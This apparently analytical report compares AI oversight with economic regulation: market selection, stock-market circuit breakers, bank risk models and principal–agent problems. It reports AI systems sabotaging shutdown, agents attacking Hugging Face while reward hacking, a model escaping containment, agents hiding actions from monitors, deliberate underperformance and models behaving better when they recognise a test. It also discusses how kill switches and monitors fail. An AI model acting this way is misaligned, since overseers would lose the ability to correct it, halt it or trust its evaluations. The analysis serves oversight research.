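Pinter holds the agent's objective fixed. Other economists worry that competition will change it, because AI systems that promote their own spread will become more common. For instance, if developers kept copying the agents with the best scores, the weight on the score in the agents' objectives might rise until Pinter's better equilibrium disappeared.

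A small experiment shows that markets can select among language-model agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents earned money by answering arithmetic questions and went bankrupt when they ran out. A market that rewarded accuracy produced accurate agents, and one that rewarded short computations produced agents that used less text. The agents had no opportunity to scheme, so the experiment doesn't test whether markets select for deception.

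In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than Pinter. In their model, machines produce both consumer goods and new machines, and each machine's software determines the split. New machines inherit the software, occasionally with small errors. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay less for machines that make too many copies of themselves. Firms then use fewer of these machines, which eventually disappear.

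If buyers see only a noisy signal of a machine's performance, prices cannot eliminate small errors. Suppose, for illustration, that an error of size d gives a machine a reproductive advantage of d, and the market penalises it by 10 × d². An error of 0.2 brings a penalty of 0.4, twice its advantage. An error of 0.05 brings a penalty of only 0.025, half its advantage, so it spreads. Better monitoring would raise the penalty, but some smaller error would still spread. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable equilibrium, machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

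The result doesn't show how long this would take. It also assumes that only prices restrain the machines, whereas people could inspect them and withdraw faulty software once consumption began to fall. *The Selfish Machine* disputes a related argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Ely and Szentes's result doesn't depend on such drives, because a slight inherited bias towards making machines is enough to produce it.

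*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that alignment can survive selection if people reward aligned systems specifically. If people share the benefits equally with all AI systems, the aligned ones are at a disadvantage. People must therefore be able to tell which systems are aligned, as in Ely and Szentes's model.

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether AI agents could discipline one another after people had lost control. In his simulation, AI agents run farms that grow either hops or barley, so they must trade to make beer. They can send the beer to humans or use it to acquire more farms. Each agent has a set of written principles, called a constitution, which the farms it acquires inherit. Agents can read each other's constitutions before trading, and they revise their own after each round.

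Simple altruists lose ground because selfish farms expand faster. Altruists do better if they refuse to trade with selfish farms. But a farm that shares its beer without checking its partners escapes punishment, so the checking can die out, and then selfish farms have the advantage again. Strict farms, which also reject partners that don't check, prevent this as long as such partners are rare. But if selfish farms become numerous by chance, strict farms have few trading partners and still give beer away. In Chassang's simplified mathematical version, a population of 11 farms whose strict members share half their output would be strict only about 0.1% of the time in the long run.

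He therefore proposes "pragmatic" farms that relax their rules when others share little. He ran each version ten times with 100 farms for 100 rounds.

| Starting rule | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99.1% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 91.8% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76.3% |
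| Relax these rules when others share little | 33.0% | 4,334 | 76.5% |

Sharing declined over time under all four rules. Chassang made farms die and constitutions change quickly to save money on the simulation, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about real systems. He also acknowledges that it may be hard to check whether an agent follows its published constitution, and that mutual discipline fails if a few large producers no longer need to trade.

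### Whether competition restrains developers

Customers give developers some reason to control their AI agents. A firm loses money if its coding agent spends time gaming tests, so it should prefer a provider whose agents do this less. Pinter suggests studying such competition in future. But buyers have to be able to tell which agents are better, which is also difficult with used cars. They also have little reason to pay extra for an agent that is less likely to harm somebody else.

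Competition can also discourage caution. Anthropic used this argument to justify changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy, first published in 2023, had committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and makes separate recommendations for the whole industry.

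Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Shapero's (2026) *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company could make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said the industry hadn't reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for.

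Suppose a pause would cost a developer 10 in lost sales and prevent harm worth 30, of which only 2 would have fallen on the developer. The pause would be worthwhile for society, but the developer would lose 8. This is an ordinary externality, and a company that had promised to put safety first could still be expected to accept that loss. Anthropic makes a different argument about the weakest protections, which is that the pause might not prevent the harm at all, because customers and influence would pass to less careful rivals.

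Whether a lone pause would have been useless depends on how rivals, customers and governments would have reacted, and Anthropic's statement doesn't settle that. The company also benefits from the change it was defending. Its explanation is better evidence that competitive pressure matters to developers than that pausing alone would have achieved nothing.

Chassang's simulation offers some support for making costly principles depend on what others do. But his pragmatic farms also refuse to trade with selfish ones when enough others share, and this refusal stops selfish farms from spreading. A developer that only relaxes its own promise puts no such pressure on its rivals, who can keep selling to the same customers.

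A law could put pressure on all developers at once. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's have already served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Following such a law doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage to competitors who must also follow it, though it may to competitors the law doesn't cover.

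## Stock-market circuit breakers and halting AI systems

A stock exchange can halt trading for every firm at once, so no firm loses business to a rival by stopping. Many exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which are rules that halt trading automatically when prices move past a set threshold. *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani, 2024) proposed similar controls for AI. The Economic Advisory Council to India's Prime Minister, where Sanjeev Sanyal is a member, published the working paper, but neither the council nor the Indian government endorses its contents.

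### AI as a complex adaptive system

A complex adaptive system has many different parts that interact and adjust to one another, so nobody can predict how the whole will behave by studying the parts separately. Ant colonies, brains and cities are standard examples. In a financial market, traders respond to prices, news and each other, and their responses change the prices everyone sees next. A small disturbance can therefore have a very large effect.

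Sanyal and colleagues think AI is similar to stock markets. They give the example of a facial-recognition program that a second program tunes by searching for better designs. If the second program begins to search differently, the first may change drastically. They conclude that regulators can't reliably sort AI systems into risk categories in advance, as the European Union's AI Act does, because a harmless system may become dangerous when people use it differently. They want regulators to set limits on AI systems and monitor them as they run.

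This description fits some AI better than others. A language model's parameters are fixed after training, and it adapts very little unless someone retrains it or gives it a memory. The description fits a large group of AI agents much better, since each can respond to what the others do. Sanyal and colleagues also still rely partly on risk categories. They want several people to approve any "high-risk" action, and their accountability rules involve classifying applications by risk.

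They propose five rules, and find a counterpart for each in the way governments regulate financial markets.

| Rule for AI | What it would require | Market counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and partitions | Limits on what a system may do, and barriers between systems | Margin requirements, settlement periods and limits on exposure |
| Overrides and chokepoints | People able to stop a system, and approval by several people for dangerous actions | Circuit breakers, and insolvency law for firms that fail |
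| Transparency | Open licences, factsheets and regular audits | Financial statements, audits and disclosure |
| Accountability | Incident reports, and liability settled in advance | Personal liability for company directors |
| A specialist regulator | An expert body with a broad mandate and a register of algorithms | The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

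The match is loosest for partitions. A margin requirement makes traders put up some of their own money before they borrow to buy shares, which limits their losses but doesn't separate them from other traders. Sanyal and colleagues take their comparison for partitions from forestry, likening them to a strip of cleared ground that stops a fire from spreading.

In July 2025 Sanyal called for an independent AI regulator modelled on SEBI. According to Business Today's *‘SEBI for AI’* (2025), he wanted it to have manual circuit breakers, mandatory audits of whether companies can explain their systems, and barriers between the AI systems of different sectors. He argued that regulators don't need to predict how AI will develop, just as they don't need to predict share prices to regulate the stock market. This is a good argument against waiting for better forecasts, but a stock-market circuit breaker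 still depends on the exchange being able to measure the current price.

### Market halts in 2010 and 2016

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell about 5% within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports investigators' finding that a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 that afternoon. Investors selling for longer-term reasons, including the fund manager, sold about 80,000 in total, while similar buyers took only about 50,000, so other traders had to absorb the difference.

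At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that during such a pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no order goes through. The pause is meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. Drum (2010) quotes the official finding that selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. Prices then steadied and began to rise.

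In slides presented later that month, the SEC (2010) also dated the rebound to the pause. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery can't have happened just because the original seller stopped. Still, a single case doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since the price might have been low enough by then to attract buyers anyway.

The pause also covered only the futures contract. At about 2:45 a second crisis began, in individual shares. American exchanges already had circuit breakers for the whole market, but the fall wasn't large enough to trigger them. In June the SEC approved a new rule for single shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that a 10% move within five minutes would now stop trading in a share for five minutes on every American exchange. A committee advising the regulators thought the five-second futures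 pause had worked well but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, worried that five seconds might be too short if a big news event moved the market.

China had a much worse experience with longer halts. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. The market closed early that day, and on 7 January it closed within half an hour of opening. Both times, the index reached the 7% threshold within minutes of trading resuming after the 15-minute halt. The securities regulator suspended the breaker on the evening of 7 January. Investors had other reasons to sell, including worries about the Chinese economy, so the breaker may have caused only part of the fall.

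Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing explain how a circuit breaker can make a fall worse in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Suppose an investor buys $200 of shares, half of it with borrowed money. A 10% fall costs him $20, a fifth of his own money. He may accept this risk as long as he can sell whenever he wants. If trading might soon stop for the day, he could be stuck with the shares while his losses grow, so he sells some now. His sale pushes the price closer to the threshold that halts trading and gives other investors a reason to sell too.

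In Chen and colleagues' model, prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the paper also finds some support for it in market data. The overall effect of a halt may be good or bad, because it hurts investors who trade to share risk but can protect those who trade on mistaken beliefs. The magnet effect was probably not a problem for the 2010 futures pause, which lasted only five seconds, because nobody needs to rush to sell before such a short delay.

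An AI agent would react in this way only if it could tell that a halt was near and would lose something if halted. An agent that gets credit only for finished tasks might hurry or hide what it was doing. This is conjecture, though OpenAI's o3 made it more plausible by sabotaging a shutdown mechanism in a staged test. Exchanges publish their thresholds so that all traders know the rules, but an AI developer could keep its threshold secret. Even then, a system that went through many halts in training might learn what triggers them.

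### The attack on Hugging Face

Market halts rely on a central venue that can stop trading, a price everyone can see, a threshold set in advance and a safe state to wait in. OpenAI lacked several of these in July 2026, when its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents were being evaluated on their cybersecurity skills. METR investigated the attack and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, which makes the attack an extreme behavior related to reward hacking.

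The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. A circuit breaker triggered by that finding could not have limited the damage, because the attack had ended a week earlier.

OpenAI did have something like a central venue, because the agents ran on computers it controlled. It could have stopped them all if it had known what they were doing. AI systems outside a developer's own premises are harder to stop. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* notes that they may run across thousands of servers and several data centres, and that a developer may have no control over open models on other people's hardware. Sanyal and colleagues recommend open licences for core algorithms, which would add to this difficulty. If people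 can download a trained model, outside experts can examine it more easily, but nobody can halt every copy.

Even a central switch may act too late. Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, points out that turning a model off doesn't recall the instructions it has already sent to other systems. If an AI agent has just ordered a payment, somebody has to stop the payment separately. Exchanges have a similar problem with trades completed before a halt, but their rules let them cancel some of these afterwards, whereas an AI developer can't cancel a payment at another company's bank.

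The lack of a visible price was a more serious problem in July. OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but had not understood what it meant. An exchange can act on a 10% fall in a share price without interpreting it, but unusual traffic might be an attack, a fault or ordinary work.

OpenAI has since tried to create a better signal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that software examines a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, and passes anything worrying to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. But outsiders can't see the signal, and a model might be able to avoid triggering it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood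 Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

People can at least set a threshold in advance. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the possible triggers, including sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding from monitoring, and causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The Secretary would first have to establish that one of these had happened. OpenAI took a week to connect the attack with its own agents, and a government department would probably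 know less.

According to Huxiu's commentary, if the government waits for deaths or losses, the switch can't prevent them, but if it acts on every anomaly, it may shut down essential services by mistake. The commentary recommends simple limits on particular actions, such as a maximum payment or a delay before an important operation. These limits are more like a market threshold, because a bank can check the size of a payment without knowing whether the AI agent behind it has gone wrong. They wouldn't help much against an attack made up of many small actions.

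Data for choosing the thresholds is also scarce. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* notes that financial firms and regulators can learn from records of previous crises, while AI has no comparable history. It adds that banks must be able to survive a crisis for 30 days, whereas regulators might have at most one day to respond to an AI emergency. But the 30 days are meant to give governments time to coordinate, and a narrower response can be almost immediate, as the futures exchange's was in 2010.

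The remaining requirement is a safe state in which to wait. During the five-second pause, traders kept their contracts and could still change their orders. A developer can similarly pause a training run by saving the model's parameters and stopping the computers. A system that helps run a hospital or a power grid is much harder to stop. The Kill Switch Act would address this by requiring developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. However, an earlier version might have the same fault, and the service would have to be compatible with that version.

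AI agents that trade on an exchange meet all of these requirements about as well as human traders do. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) covers this case. The regulator can halt the market without understanding or even identifying the agents.

### Training pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI halted some of its own work twice after the attack, and people made the decision both times. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while it tested its models and safeguards on a smaller scale. OpenAI was worried about both the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

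The August reforms included a rule much like a circuit breaker. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause an activity if an alert suggests a serious security violation and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule sets the time limit in advance but leaves the decision to people.

On 20 September a research model in training got past a restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that should have followed failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. If the August rule covered this run, staff missed its deadline by about two hours.

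The monitoring was much better than in July, when OpenAI needed days to identify its own agents, but the failure came after the alert. An exchange's pause is part of the software that matches orders, and every trade has to go through that software. OpenAI's shutdown had to act on a separate training run, and the alert was of little use while the connection between the two didn't work.

OpenAI then suspended all training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other uses that gave them access to tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming on 1 October. The company also plans to retrain the model involved from scratch, with further work on alignment. A trading halt, by contrast, gives investors time to think, and the same traders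 can return when the exchange reopens.

These pauses are some evidence against the view that competition prevents a developer from stopping alone. But they were short and came after incidents that had embarrassed OpenAI. They don't show that the company would accept a long pause because of a danger that had not yet caused harm, as Anthropic had promised to do in its old policy.

A government might act sooner than a company, which Huxiu's commentary warns could delay to protect its profits if it had sole control over the switch. But the commentary also warns that a government could use the switch against companies it dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, thinks it is dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act answers some of this by having an official order the shutdown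 and the developer carry it out. But it applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they offer to outside users, so it might not cover an unreleased research model like the one that escaped in September.

### The cost of partitions

Sanyal and colleagues would rather put barriers between AI systems, so that a failure can't spread, than rely on anyone stopping a system in time. They would require these barriers however safe each system seemed. They particularly want to prevent an "Internet of Everything" in which transport, power and finance all depend on connected machines.

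Suppose a city has 20 AI systems, and each exchanges data with all the others. There are 190 connections, and one failure could reach all 20 systems. If the city divides them into four isolated groups of five, a failure can reach only five. But this removes 150 of the 190 connections, including harmless ones. The ambulance service's system, for instance, might no longer receive the hospitals' data on which of them has a free bed.

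A rule that ignored risk would remove that connection even if it saved lives and had never caused trouble. A more sensible rule would cut connections where a failure would do a lot of damage and the benefit is small. Regulators would then have to estimate risks in advance, which Sanyal and colleagues hoped to avoid.

Barriers inside a developer's systems also cost money. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards took a lot of engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its research. In August, many tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company gave priority to safety work because strict isolation would otherwise have delayed it too.

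The barriers may also fail. The 1,200 agents in the July evaluation were supposed to be isolated, yet they exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Before restarting training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to get out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet and communicate across barriers. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no easy way out that its monitors would also have missed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on isolation alone, although it still trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

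Partitions also don't protect separate systems that share a fault. Sanyal's own example in 2025 was an outage the year before, apparently the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a software update brought airports and cash machines to a standstill. The airports and banks all got the faulty update from the same supplier, not from one another. If hospitals and banks use the same AI model, a barrier between them won't stop it from making the same mistake in both places. They would need different models, which would cost more, and one of the models might be worse.

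### Several layers of oversight

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, also treat AI as a complex adaptive system, but they emphasise overlapping checks more. Their proposal covers only AI in finance, where they think the usual periodic reviews of banks' models are too slow. Software running alongside each AI model would check its behaviour and could restrict or isolate it within milliseconds. Each firm would combine the reports from all its models, so that its risk officers could notice when several went wrong together and trigger a circuit breaker. Regulators would look for patterns across firms, and independent auditors would check the results.

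Kurshan and colleagues use the example of spoofing, in which a trader moves the price by placing orders he doesn't intend to complete. In an earlier simulation, a trading program whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing by itself. In another, a program learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary dealing, until a second program trained to detect spoofing forced it to trade honestly. Kurshan and colleagues would place such a detector beside each trading model. The firm would also have a broader version to catch spoofing that several agents carried out together, because each agent's orders might look innocent on their own.

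Combining reports in this way might have helped in July 2026. The agents exchanged an average of about 60 messages and files each, which may not have looked alarming for a single agent, but a total of 70,000 among agents that weren't supposed to communicate would have been hard to miss. Overlapping checks also provide a backup if one fails, as in September, when a person eventually stopped the run after the automatic shutdown had failed.

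But Kurshan and colleagues didn't build their four layers or test them together. The simulations they cite tested individual detectors in artificial markets where researchers already knew what spoofing looked like. A detector trained on known misconduct may miss a new kind, such as the attack organised by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had not foreseen.

Their design also creates new connections between firms. Regulators could send compulsory updates to the controls at every firm, which would be useful in an emergency, but a faulty update could disable or disrupt them all at once, much as in the outage Sanyal described. Kurshan and colleagues recommend using checks that differ in design and supplier, but this wouldn't help if every check had to follow the same bad instruction.

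### Systems that improve themselves

Sanyal and colleagues concede in a single sentence that capital markets have no parallel to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better version of itself, which then helps to build a better one still. They go on to argue that expertise, transparency, control points and accountability are useful for AI anyway. But their summary begins with the danger that AI might improve itself beyond human control, so the comparison with markets is weakest for the first danger they raise.

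Traders adapt to circuit breakers, as the investors Chen and colleagues describe do by selling early, but they can't redesign the exchange or become far more capable between halts. An AI system that improved itself might do both, so the same limit and switch that contained one version might not contain the next. Sanyal and colleagues recommend reviewing the limits regularly, which would work only if people could review them faster than the system changed.

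According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. People who wanted to halt a dangerous model would then depend on other models to alert them, and perhaps to keep the shutdown switch working.

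## Banks' own risk models and developers' own safety tests

To stop a dangerous AI system or prevent its release, a regulator has to know that it is dangerous, and most of the measurements come from its developer. Bank supervisors have relied on banks' own measurements of risk since the 1990s, and economists have checked some of these against what happened later.

### Why banks compute their own capital requirements

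A bank's capital is the money its owners have put in, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers lose anything. Governments insure deposits and often rescue large banks, so a bank's owners don't bear the whole cost if it fails. This gives the bank a reason to take more risk and hold less capital than is good for everyone else. Supervisors therefore require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital.

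The Basel Committee, which agrees international standards for banks, introduced a simple capital rule in 1988. The rule sorted assets into a few classes and gave each class a fixed risk weight. A bank multiplied its assets by their weights and had to hold capital equal to 8% of the total. But a bank could lend to a riskier firm in the same class and charge more interest without holding more capital.

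The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, tried to fix this by letting banks use their own models. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default within a year, and a higher probability leads to a higher risk weight. The bank knows its borrowers better than the supervisor does, so its estimates should be more accurate than a few fixed classes. The supervisor approves the models, but many banks have more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

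The bank also gains from a low estimate. Suppose it has lent 1 billion euros. At an average risk weight of 75%, the loans count as 750 million, and the bank must hold 8% of that, or 60 million, as capital. If its models bring the average weight down to 50%, it needs only 40 million. The 20 million this frees could support another 500 million of similar lending, although the original loans are as risky as before.

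### What banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's loan register to find out what banks did with this freedom. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample applied to use their own models, but these made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models for one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank reported risk estimates both for loans where the estimate determined its capital and for loans where it didn't.

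| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates that determined capital were too low in every year. A recession could have caused this in 2008 and 2009, but the same banks' other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

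The two groups of loans might also have gone to different borrowers. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed in the same year from two banks, one whose risk estimate determined how much capital it had to hold and one whose estimate didn't. The first bank's estimate of the same firm's default risk was 22–29% lower.

Banks underestimated risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, they reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of these loans defaulted. The rules required 1.9 euros of capital for every 100 euros of unsecured lending in this group, but would have required 6.1 euros at the actual default rate. Banks with less capital also reported lower risk for the same firm. Across all these portfolios, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for unsecured lending by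 34.7 billion euros, or 76%.

Banks' default estimates for loans made in the 12 months after the reform fell short of actual defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more than their estimates for loans made in the 12 months before. In 2010 the difference was about 1 point. Banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which didn't change significantly when those loans moved to the new system.

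Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable information that doesn't appear in a firm's accounts, such as doubts about its managers. Banks can leave this information out without anyone lying, and a supervisor who has approved the model would find the omission very hard to detect. The interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier, but Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayments and firms' accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample.

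*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied trading, where errors show up much sooner. A bank reports its value-at-risk, a loss that its trading positions should exceed on only one day in 100. If the figure is accurate, losses should exceed it on about 0.63 days a quarter. In 497 quarterly observations of large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013, losses exceeded it on an average of 0.09 days a quarter before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The average over the whole period was 0.54, close to the expected number.

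Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its reported risk figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. Taking more risk shouldn't cause this, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher figure. They also allowed for shocks that hit all banks at once and for lasting differences in banks' skill.

Supervisors penalise banks whose losses exceed their reported value-at-risk too often. In its basic form, the rule sets a bank's required capital at 3 times its ten-day value-at-risk. The multiplier starts to rise at five excess losses in a year and reaches 4 at ten. If a bank's true figure is 15 million euros but it reports 10 million, it holds 30 million of capital instead of 45 million. If its gains and losses follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the reported figure about 15 times in a year, and it will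 get the highest multiplier. Its requirement then rises only to 40 million, still less than if it had reported the true figure. The closer supervision that accompanies the penalty may be a stronger deterrent.

Banks that had just passed the limit of four excess losses, and so already faced this closer supervision, had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below the limit. Worse models could explain the difference, but Begley and colleagues think model quality is unlikely to change sharply at the limit.

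Banks can also choose a lenient way to calculate risk or a lenient way to test their models. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little capital tend to choose less conservative ways of calculating market risk. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees and commissions. This income can offset trading losses, so a bad model may pass the test.

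### Developers' tests of their own models

AI developers also measure the risk that determines which precautions they must take. Their safety frameworks generally call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches some level of dangerous capability. The developer designs many of the tests for that capability, runs them and interprets the results. Finding that a model is below the level saves the developer money and time, just as a low estimate of default risk lets a bank hold less capital. Mehta has adapted bank capital rules for AI developers, but neither bank study mentions AI, so applying their results to safety tests is this report's own inference.

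Developers have at least as much discretion over their safety tests as banks have over their risk models. Even METR, which doesn't sell the model, got estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranging from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A developer also chooses which tools a model gets in a test, how many attempts it may make and how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities.

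None of this shows that AI developers understate risk as the German banks did. OpenAI paused training in August partly because of its own evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, so developers sometimes act on unwelcome results. The bank studies are still a reason to check whether developers understate risk, and they suggest looking most closely at those that are short of money or close to a threshold.

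AI developers' own measurements are harder to check than banks' risk models. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads", which bears on how close AI systems are to improving themselves. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. The ratings might be too high or too low, and it isn't clear which error would suit Anthropic, since a high figure could attract investors but also alarm governments.

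Behn and colleagues could estimate the missing capital because they could check whether each borrower defaulted within the year. No comparable event shows whether Claude really led a project. Similarly, a model that passes a safety test may be in use for years before it encounters the situation the test was meant to represent.

Regulators might learn from how developers treat their own models, much as Behn and colleagues learned from interest rates. A company that reports low risk but keeps the model away from most of its own staff may have doubts it did not report.

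### Models that recognise a test

Bankers may be selective about what they put into a risk model, but the model calculates the same way whether or not an examiner is watching. An AI model, however, may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to apply written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They then tested the models in more than 180 artificial environments that differed from the training. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

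One of the environments resembles the bank's situation. The model had to answer chemistry questions but came across a document saying developers would not release a model that scored too well. Before the new training, o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose to stay below the limit.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning and let the models continue from there. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more common when it didn't. Some of the drop in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may therefore reflect models recognising tests rather than behaving better in general. The environments were artificial, so the percentages don't show how often the models would act covertly in ordinary use.

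Later in 2025 Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without relying on what the model wrote. When its researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

By February 2026, the problem had begun to limit what outside testers could conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document published with the model, says that Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

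Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently in tests, because their software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. But engineers had written that software, so investigators could find people who knew what it did. As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic set out to build a model that behaves better in tests. If a model does so anyway, its developer may not know, and could mislead the regulator while reporting every result honestly.

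Testers can make evaluations look more like ordinary use, for instance by basing them on real tasks, and can keep monitoring an AI model after its release. A bank supervisor also compares a risk model's predictions with later losses, but doesn't have to hide the comparison from the risk model.

### Two layers of delegation

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations and the impact on financial stability* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) treats financial supervision as a principal–agent problem that AI makes worse, with the supervisor as principal and the bank as agent. The supervisor cannot write rules for every contingency, and a bank that expects a rescue has a reason to gamble. Risk also cannot be measured directly, so after a large loss it can be hard to tell misconduct from bad luck.

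When the bank starts using AI, it also becomes a principal, with the AI system as its agent. The supervisor must now rely on a bank that can't fully observe its own system. For example, a system told to maximise profit might find that it could trigger a wave of forced sales and a government bailout, without anyone at the bank having asked it to. A supervisor who uses AI can't fully observe her own system either.

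Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that existing ways of managing the relationship between supervisors and banks will be inadequate. They also expect AI to gain larger rents from its private information because it can take more actions unobserved. This second claim is less certain, since an agent's rent also depends on its objectives and on how its principal can reward it.

This argument about AI in finance also fits AI developers. Suppose a developer's evaluations reveal a dangerous tendency 60% of the time, and the developer reports 80% of what it finds. The regulator then hears about 48% of dangerous tendencies. Large fines for concealment might raise that share to 60% by getting the developer to report everything it finds, but they wouldn't make the model easier to test. They might also discourage the developer from looking. If it ran fewer tests and found only 40% of dangerous tendencies,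 the regulator would learn less than before, even with full reporting.

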